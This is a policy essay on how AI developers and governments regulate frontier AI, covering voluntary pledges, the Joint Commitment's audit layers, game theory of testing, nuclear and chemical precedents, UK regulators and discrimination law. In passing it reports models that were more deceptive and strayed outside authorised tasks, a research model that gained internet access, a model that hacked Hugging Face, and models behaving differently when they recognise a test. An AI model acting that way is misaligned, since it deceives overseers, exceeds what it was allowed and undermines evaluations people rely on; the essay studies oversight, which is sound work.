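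Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it replaced its 2023 commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that the new, narrower commitment was to delay development if the company believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful developers carried on. The argument is serious because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from another company's model. But a promise that lapses whenever a rival is ahead protects the public least when competition is fiercest, which is when protection is most needed.

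Companies have also withheld models and paused work when no law required it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

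On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

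These decisions cost money, and they are the best evidence that a developer's own standards can stop a launch. Their effect on the wider risk was probably small. Forecasters at the research group AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Each company also chose why to stop and when to start again, and could have changed its mind without breaking a rule.

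### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, six companies signed a new agreement with President Trump. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, were not among them. The two-page document has two names, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

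- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
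- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Joint Commitment improves on the 2023 promises in two ways. It applies during training, so it covers the months when a company uses a model only internally, and it lets someone outside the company notice a failure. But it covers fewer subjects. None of its four layers deals with discrimination or mentions the theft of model weights.

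It also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He argued that models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. If that were true, the external auditors in the third layer could not do their job either. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. As Duball points out, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which might pursue a developer over a false public promise.

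Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the agreement "a start", and according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as in many ways a positive move towards self-regulation. But Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm.

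The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the White House's Super Intelligence Force and agreed on the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) took them from the White House's statement, which lists Elon Musk's company as SpaceX instead of xAI.

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
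| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying | End of January 2027 |

The companies promised to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline in the table before an outsider had examined a single control. The board committee could meet a month after the hiring deadline with no audit findings to discuss. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement saying only that the companies "will aim to" hold this meeting. Each company also sets its own "minimum internal standards", so two companies may meet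 the January deadline with very different controls.

The agreement does not define an independent auditor either. Avani Desai, the chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow examination of them and issues a favourable report. The developer has kept its promise, but a customer may take the report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties, work to defined criteria and have their own work reviewed.

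Schellman sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business. The example is still fair, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and negotiates what the auditor may see. It is harder to decide which profession should do the work. An audit firm knows how to check records and resist a client's pressure, but may not notice that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A specialist in model behaviour might notice, but may depend on the same developers for access and future work. Desai accepts that neither background is enough alone and recommends combining them. If accreditation became a condition, the White House would also have to make sure it did not exclude the small technical groups that know the models best.

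In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as commitments to a "human-centred approach" to AI. It is much harder to check whether a company has kept such a commitment than whether it has met a deadline for hiring an auditor.

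### Why a company may cut testing that it would like everyone to do

OpenAI's executives called for faster testing, and the company ignored staff concerns about security, months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Duball takes this account from a New York Times report based on company emails. People who care about safety may still hurry if they expect a competitor to launch first.

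A simple example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how this happens. Companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each can test fully or cut its testing short. The numbers show how good each outcome is for a company, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
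| **A cuts testing** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests fully, A gets 3 by testing fully and 4 by cutting tests, because cutting lets A launch first and win customers. If B cuts tests, A gets 1 by testing fully and 2 by cutting. So A does better by cutting no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both cut and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested fully. A promise to test doesn't change these payoffs unless a company loses something by breaking it.

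A penalty can make testing the better choice for A whatever B does. Suppose a regulator takes 2 points from any company that cuts testing. If B tests, A gets 3 points by testing and 2 by cutting. If B cuts testing, A gets 1 by testing and 0 by cutting. Any certain penalty above 1 point has this effect. If the regulator catches only one offender in five, the penalty has to exceed 5 points, so a large fine may deter nobody when regulators can't easily see whether companies test.

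Even without a regulator, customers, insurers and business partners can avoid a company that cuts its testing, but only if they find out. They could learn of it from an external auditor if somebody publishes the findings.

Companies that expect to meet the same rivals again have another reason not to cut testing. Suppose companies A and B each test as long as the other does, and both stop for good once either cuts its testing. A company that cuts gains 1 point in that round and loses 1 point in every round afterwards. Cutting is then worthwhile only if the company gives each round less than half the weight of the one before it. Under these conditions, a promise that depends on what rivals do, like OpenAI's, can help to keep everyone testing, because each company knows that if it cuts, the others will too.

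AI development strains this arrangement in two ways. Companies cannot easily see how well their rivals test, so they may wrongly suspect them of cutting back on testing and then cut back too. And a company that expects one breakthrough to decide the contest has little reason to care about later rounds.

The table also leaves out a company's own losses from a bad model. A model that deceives customers or acts outside its task is a poor product, which may be partly why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies have less commercial reason to prevent harm that falls mainly on outsiders, such as job applicants unfairly rejected by a customer's system or people targeted by an attacker using stolen weights.

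### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries have regulated themselves long enough for researchers to measure the results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no independent inspection and no real penalty for members who ignored the codes.

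In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies, using the emissions that factories must report to the US government. Members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied more than 3,000 plants in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). They estimated that joining raised a plant's air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Membership may have protected companies' reputations without changing much at their factories.

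The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership made an accident at a plant roughly 70% less likely. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours and is harder to trace. If AI companies behave similarly, they will keep promises about models that break into other people's systems more reliably than promises about fairness.

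American nuclear operators built a much stricter scheme. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The institute's teams, which include experienced staff from other operators, inspect and grade each plant. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. In 2010, James Ellis, then head of the institute, told the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none.

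The institute deserves only part of the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, tightened its supervision in the same period. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, since a reactor with fewer unplanned shutdowns sells more electricity. But the scheme had every feature that changes the result in the payoff table. Operators that performed poorly paid more for insurance, their peers could see their performance, and the same companies met year after year. They also knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

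The Joint Commitment borrows the outside inspection and the reports to the board. It lacks shared grades, an insurer that charges careless companies more, and the backing of a regulator that can order a shutdown. That power mattered at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania where inspectors found operators asleep on duty. The institute had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987. The institute then sent the owner a severe letter about its senior managers, and the company's two top executives left within about a year.

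## Can sector regulators cover a model that has no single use?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close the Peach Bottom nuclear plant because nobody may run a commercial reactor in the United States without its licence. Similarly, most sector regulators can inspect a company, give it orders and punish it once it does something that brings it under their authority. Building a general-purpose model usually doesn't bring a developer under any regulator's authority.

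### What brings a regulator in

Some regulators' powers depend on a product's intended use. In Britain, software counts as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. A company that sells a program for spotting skin cancer must meet the device rules before selling it. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot normally falls outside those rules, even if thousands of people use the chatbot to check photographs of their moles.

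Bank supervisors have authority over firms. A bank needs permission to operate, and its supervisor can then ask about almost anything that might endanger the bank, including its software.

Other powers apply only to certain activities. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against search services, pornography sites and services where users share content with each other. Some AI chatbots are none of these. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, acknowledged this possible gap in February 2026 and said the government was seeking powers to close it, according to the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). The committee, made up of MPs and peers, was examining whether British law protects people from harm by AI.

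A company that trains a general-purpose model isn't selling a diagnostic device, taking deposits or running a search engine. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Ofcom's powers over AI are "really at the deployment and use-case level" (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026, the record of a hearing with three regulators).

The main British exception is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law across the economy. William Malcolm, one of its directors, told the same hearing that its remit extends from training a model to the app on somebody's phone, wherever a company processes personal data. The ICO can therefore pursue a developer directly, which Ofcom and the bank supervisors normally can't. But its remit is limited to personal data, and a model can explain how to make a pathogen without processing any. Malcolm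 also accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models", meaning general-purpose models.

### One model, four uses

Suppose an American developer releases a model in Britain. A lender uses it to screen loan applicants, a health company to advise patients, an electricity company to draft code, and a criminal to break into computers.

The lender is the easiest to regulate. It needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which can demand records, restrict its business and fine it. The FCA does not normally approve the software a lender adopts, so it would probably look at the model only after the lender had begun using it. The ICO enforces conditions on decisions made without meaningful human involvement, and discrimination law applies to the lender whatever software it uses.

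The ICO is also gaining the power to make a company pay for a technical report by an outside expert. Malcolm said this would let his office "look under the hood" at how companies build and test these systems. But if the unfairness comes from the underlying model, the lender can only work around it or stop using the model, because it can't retrain the model itself.

The rules that apply to the health company depend largely on how it describes its product. If it sells an app for diagnosing symptoms, it must first satisfy the device rules enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). A patient who describes the same symptoms to the developer's own chatbot may get the same wrong answer from the same model, but the MHRA would probably have no device to regulate. Even with the app, the health company may not know that the developer has changed the model since the last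 tests.

Ofgem, the energy regulator, can inspect the electricity company's security and ask how its engineers check code before they install it. Ofgem has no general power to ask the developer why the model keeps making a particular mistake. This matters more when many companies use one model. A water company, a hospital and a railway could all install code with the same weakness, and each would answer to a different regulator, which would see only one case.

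The criminal has no licence for a sector regulator to revoke. The police can arrest attackers after an attack or an attempt, if they can reach them, but no sector regulator was responsible for checking beforehand how much the model would help. AISI may have checked, if the developer agreed.

| Use | Who can act | Against whom | When | Can they see inside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening loan applicants | FCA, ICO and the equality regulator | The lender; the ICO also the developer, over personal data | Mostly after use begins | Partly, through a technical report to the ICO |
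| Advising patients through a medical app | MHRA | The app's supplier | Before sale and afterwards | They see evidence about the app, and seldom the model beneath it |
| Advising patients through a general chatbot | Usually no health regulator | Nobody | Not applicable | No |
| Drafting code for an electricity company | Ofgem | The electricity company | During operation and after an incident | No |
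| Helping a criminal break into computers | Police | The criminal | After an attack or attempt | No; AISI may test by agreement |

Lawmakers can base a legal duty on what a model can do. Narayan told the committee that the government had singled out models' ability to create child sexual abuse material, and that developers would face distinct criminal liability for it. Britain has no similar offence for releasing a model that is very good at hacking.

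### Where sector regulation works

The case for existing regulators is strongest where an AI system does one job and somebody already knows what good performance looks like. In California, for example, a driverless taxi company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run cars without a driver and another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. The Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend the first permit, as it did with Cruise in October 2023 after one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian. One of the department's stated reasons was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, whereas an AI developer that misled AISI would have no permit to suspend.

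On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). It continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

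California didn't need to read the model's weights to do this, because bad driving happens in public. The state could ban the cars from the roads where they had failed and leave the rest of the service running. Shutting down the whole service might have caused more injuries than it prevented, since Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

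Federal law adds a remedy for faults that affect every car. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to recall the vehicles and fix the defect, often with a software update if the cars are driverless. Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of which had no fix yet.

Utah is introducing AI prescribing more gradually. On 5 October the state began a pilot in which software from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical treatments. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly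 sample.

A clean record with the first 100 patients rules out only error rates above roughly 3%, because a system that makes a serious error in 3% of cases still has about a one-in-20 chance of getting through 100 patients without one (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That may be good enough for acne cream, since a poor choice usually means sore skin and another appointment, but it would be far too weak for a drug that can kill. Utah's short list keeps such drugs out of the pilot.

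Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission, also told the committee that healthcare was well regulated and that her staff could work with its regulators on AI. Lord Harper, a member of the government that designed the British approach, made a similar argument in a debate republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and opposed a single AI regulator. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that the law professor Niloufer Selvadurai welcomed Australia's decision to rely on existing law because AI has such "diverse applications".

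These arguments work well for an acne service or a taxi, where one company is responsible for a known task and a regulator can limit that task. But restricting a general-purpose model to a short list of permitted answers would remove most of its value. The AI ethicist Rebecca Johnson told IDM that relying on older laws for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as produce text, was "like trying to regulate drones with road rules". She said some road rules would apply to a drone, but they wouldn't cover most of the risks.

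### What financial regulators could ask for

Finance is a good test because few sectors have regulators with as much money, expertise and power. In April 2026 the US Federal Reserve and the Treasury called the heads of the largest American banks to an extraordinary meeting about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve then had no access to the model for at least three months. Anthropic had given access to selected banks and other institutions, some of which used the time to repair their systems. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

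A supervisor could summon the chief executives of the country's biggest banks at short notice, but it couldn't, or at least didn't, obtain the model it was warning them about, and some of the banks it supervised knew more about the threat than it did.

The same month, Canada's bank regulator emailed banks' technology chiefs a warning that named Claude Mythos, according to a document released under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

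On 15 May the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said in a joint statement that current frontier models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. RegTech Analyst's *Bank, FCA and Treasury set out AI resilience rules* lists the areas where they expected firms to act, including board oversight, security spending, fixing weaknesses, managing suppliers and recovering from attacks.

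But the statement only told firms how the FCA would interpret existing rules and created no new requirements, according to Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026). A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026) notes that it was addressed to regulated firms and the companies that run payment and settlement systems, which left out the developers whose models had caused the alarm.

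At the end of May, the European Central Bank told banks to fix their technology faster. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) reported that American regulators had set no formal expectations at that point. The Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, issued more warnings in July (PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were increasing their scrutiny further by October.

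This quick response was probably useful, because a bank that repairs a weakness is safer from every attacker, including those who use a model no government has tested. Regulators could press for those repairs without waiting for a new law, but their power also depends on how freely supervisors can use it. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked US regulators to scrap recent policies that made it harder for examiners to criticise banks, warning that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

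British financial regulators have one way to oversee a technology supplier. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if a failure in its services could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then make rules for those services and demand information about them. If most British banks came to depend on one developer's model, this power could bring the developer under supervision. But it covers only the services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, not an attacker's use of the same model against a bank. The Act also gives regulators no general power to test the model for hacking ability or hold back its release.

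### A parliamentary verdict on the British approach

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators dealing with some harms from AI but no single body co-ordinating them. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that British law applies to AI mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators have no power to test systems before release or to stop a release that poses an unacceptable risk.

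The hearings support that description. When Baroness Chakrabarti asked the three regulators whether any could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance, Stephenson said her regulator could not. Malcolm said companies had to consult the ICO about high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO had "no veto as such". In another hearing Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked Narayan whether the government had finished the analysis of gaps in AI regulation that a Commons committee requested in 2023. He replied that he had not seen an analysis covering AI as a whole. His department had looked for gaps in online safety and found the chatbot gap, but he could not say whether regulators outside his department had looked.

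Some uses have no strong regulator. Stephenson gave the example of the British tax authority using data to look for parents who were claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the parents had not permanently left. This was partly because some had flown out and come home over the Irish land border, so the travel data did not include their return. Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the legal charity JUSTICE, described policing as a "wild west" in which 43 territorial forces could each deploy AI in their own way, with no central capacity to test it (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

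The committee's most important finding for general-purpose models is that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. The committee wrote that existing laws "are not directed to the actor that may be best placed" to avert the risk (quoted in So, 2026, *Human rights committee urges UK government to introduce new AI legislation*).

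A developer can do this with ordinary contract terms. Suppose the health company in the example accepts a contract that limits the developer's liability to one year's fees, say £50,000. A patient follows bad advice from the app, sues the health company and wins £2 million. The company can recover at most £50,000 from the developer, even if the model was at fault. Because the patient did not sign that contract, they could also sue the developer for negligence, but they would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and had been careless.

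Such terms can also leave a fault unrepaired when everyone would gain from fixing it. Suppose a fault costs 50 customers an average of £100,000 each a year in compensation, and the developer could fix it for £1 million. The fix would save £5 million a year in total. But a single customer that paid for it would save only £100,000 a year, and the developer would save nothing, because the contracts leave the customers to pay the compensation. The customers could split the bill if they knew they shared the problem, or they could switch to a better model, but both are hard when they work in different industries and cannot examine the model.

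In July, however, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert panel on technology and English law, concluded that contract, negligence and other established law can largely handle harm from AI without a special liability regime. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises its reasoning. A developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a customer that uses it in an unusual way without testing should bear the consequences. It would be unfair to blame the developer if a bank gave the model the wrong applicant's file.

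But the taskforce mainly considered whether a victim has somebody to sue, while the committee also cared whether the company that pays could have prevented the harm. The taskforce's statement gives the committee some support on the second point. The taskforce expects companies to keep dividing AI risk mainly through contracts, and developers of general-purpose models to be generally less exposed than those who build narrow applications. Strict liability, where a victim need not prove carelessness, typically applies only if the AI is part of a physical product. A faulty model in a bedside monitor could therefore lead to a strict liability claim, while the same model in a phone app would not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing these rules.

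The government had two months to reply to the committee. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, says the 14 November deadline passed without a response. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also says that ministers had made no commitments.

Narayan came closest to answering this question in his February evidence. He compared AI to statistical methods and the internet, which governments do not license as they do medicines, and said regulators should enforce the law after release while AISI worked with developers beforehand. He called AISI's early access to models "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to give AISI statutory powers. The US government's 2026 request that developers withhold new models from AISI weakens his case.

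### Would the proposed repairs work?

A central co-ordinating body would deal with the most obvious weakness of relying on separate regulators. Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Four of them have co-operated through a forum since 2020. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, notes that the government warned in 2021 of contradictory rules and overlapping duties across sectors.

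Lefley favoured an authority with a permanent duty to look for gaps, leaving existing regulators in charge of their own fields. She called this "a good middle ground". Such an authority might have noticed the 43 police forces with 43 policies, or the same coding fault in a railway and a hospital. But with only a duty to look, it would have no more power than AISI to make a developer submit a model for testing.

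The committee wants a much stronger body that could set codes of practice, require transparency and punish wrongdoing. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a regulator that could also take systems off the market. Breeze said Ofcom would want any central body to delegate to it in areas where Ofcom has the expertise. That seems sensible for online safety, but someone would still have to oversee the developer's work before the model is used in a particular sector.

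Sharing technical staff would help the smaller regulators most. Ofcom told the committee it had about 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's whole budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, and Stephenson said a lack of capacity was a bigger problem than a lack of powers when her staff investigated discrimination. A shared team could examine both a lender's system and a hospital's for the commission. Narayan said the government had announced a fund to build regulators' AI capability.

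Skilled staff still need access to the models. The Federal Reserve's problem with Claude Mythos Preview was access, which more engineers would not have solved. Using AISI's testers as the shared team could make access harder if developers became less open with them. A legal right to obtain models would reduce that risk. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British AI safety policy, including the lack of such a right and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system.

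Only one of these repairs, putting duties on the developer, would do much about the criminal in the example. It would also let the lender receive the developer's test results on unfair treatment, the health company get notice before the model changed, and every infrastructure operator hear about a coding fault at once. Lefley compared this to the law on knives, which punishes people who threaten others with them but also restricts who may make and sell certain kinds.

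The committee recommends duties that vary with a company's role in the supply chain, and prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Its risk categories are hard to apply to general-purpose models, though. Rijo reports that the committee's examples of low-risk uses include planning social events and shopping. The same model can do these tasks and also find a way into a hospital's network. Parliament would have to judge the developer's model by what it can do and the deployer's product by what people use it for. Ritchie and colleagues propose a similar division, with a flexible new regulator for the development of the most advanced models.

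Enforcement would be difficult because the leading developers are mostly American. Breeze thought large technology companies had enough staff and investment in Britain to take its regulators seriously. For companies with less staff and investment there, Ofcom can use the Online Safety Act to ask a court to make internet providers restrict access to a service. It had not yet tested this power in February. A similar power over AI might block a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers, but not an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

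## Does existing discrimination law cover unfair AI decisions?

Discrimination law already covers most decisions about jobs, loans and housing, whether a manager or an AI model makes them. That is the best argument for leaving fairness to existing law. But a rejected applicant usually has to prove discrimination without seeing the system or knowing what happened to other applicants.

Fairness also depends on context much more than safety does. If a model can explain how to make a pathogen, it can do so for almost any user, so testers can look for that ability once, before release. Whether a model's decisions are fair depends on who is applying, for what, and which data the deployer gives it. A model that ranks nurses fairly for a hospital in Leeds may rank warehouse workers unfairly in Texas. The developer can't determine before release whether the model will be fair in each case, because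 it hasn't seen either group of applicants.

### What a test of the model can show

Researchers can still check whether an applicant's name affects a model's decisions. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues asked five models to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They randomly assigned names typical of Black or white men and women, so the CVs in each group were equally strong on average. The models scored women higher than similar men, and Black men lower than similar white men. At some cut-off scores, these gaps would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

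Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different pattern in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). In a simple test, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

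Both teams tested GPT-4o, among other models, yet Black men fared worse in one study and better in the other. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the exact gaps matter less than how easily they changed. A developer could pass a simple test honestly and still sell a model that discriminates once an employer adds its own instructions. Karvonen and Marks also brought every gap below 2.5 points by weakening the parts of the model's internal calculations that represented race and sex, a repair that only someone with access to the model's internals can make.

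Swapping the names on CVs shows whether a model treats otherwise identical CVs differently, but it can't detect every kind of unfairness. A model may also mark down something that is more common in one group, such as a two-year gap in employment. It would mark down the gap under any name, and mothers and people who have been seriously ill would lose out more often. To find that, somebody has to compare the results for real applicants across groups.

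### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces job discrimination law, alleged that the tutoring company iTutorGroup set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant discovered this by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

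Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral produces a much worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. This is the more likely problem with AI, since few employers would tell a model to reject older people, but a model can learn a similar pattern from past hiring decisions.

*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, sets out how a US court decides a claim that hiring software disadvantages a protected group. The applicant first has to identify a specific practice and show that it has a statistically significant effect on the group. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to use another method that would have served it as well without the same effect. For example, a delivery company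 whose software marks down gaps in employment would have to explain how those gaps relate to delivering parcels.

Since 1978, American agencies have used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to decide when a difference in selection rates deserves attention. Each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Suppose an employer selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's is 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67, so the employer fails the test. It would have needed to select at least 48 women to pass.

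Failing the four-fifths rule doesn't prove discrimination, because chance alone can produce a wide gap, especially when there are few applicants. Suppose a tool gives men and women equal chances and selects 60 of 100 men but only 40 of 100 women. A gap at least that wide would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If the tool selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio is still 0.67, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide about half the time. A small employer may therefore never have enough applicants to show whether its software is fair.

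People also disagree about how to measure fairness. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and 60 in group A and 40 in group B would repay it. A lender with a perfect model would approve exactly those people. This is fair by one common measure, because everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the approval rates are 60% and 40%, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule.

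To equalise the rates, the lender could approve 50 people from each group. It would then have to refuse ten people in group A who would repay and lend to ten in group B who wouldn't. The lender can't satisfy both measures while the groups differ in how many people would repay. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general result of this kind in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

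A government that wanted a general fairness test before release would have to choose between such measures for every use at once. Disparate impact law handles the conflict better because it lets a court consider the reason for a difference between groups. The lender in the example could argue that it needs to predict repayment. The applicants could reply that the repayment records reflect years of worse loan terms for group B, or that another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

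### Can applicants sue the software supplier?

Employers and lenders are clearly responsible for the tools they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender also has to give a rejected applicant specific reasons, even if a complex model made the decision, but federal law gives job applicants no general right to an explanation.

It is less certain whether the software's supplier is responsible too. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the federal court in San Francisco. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but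 let the disparate impact claims proceed.

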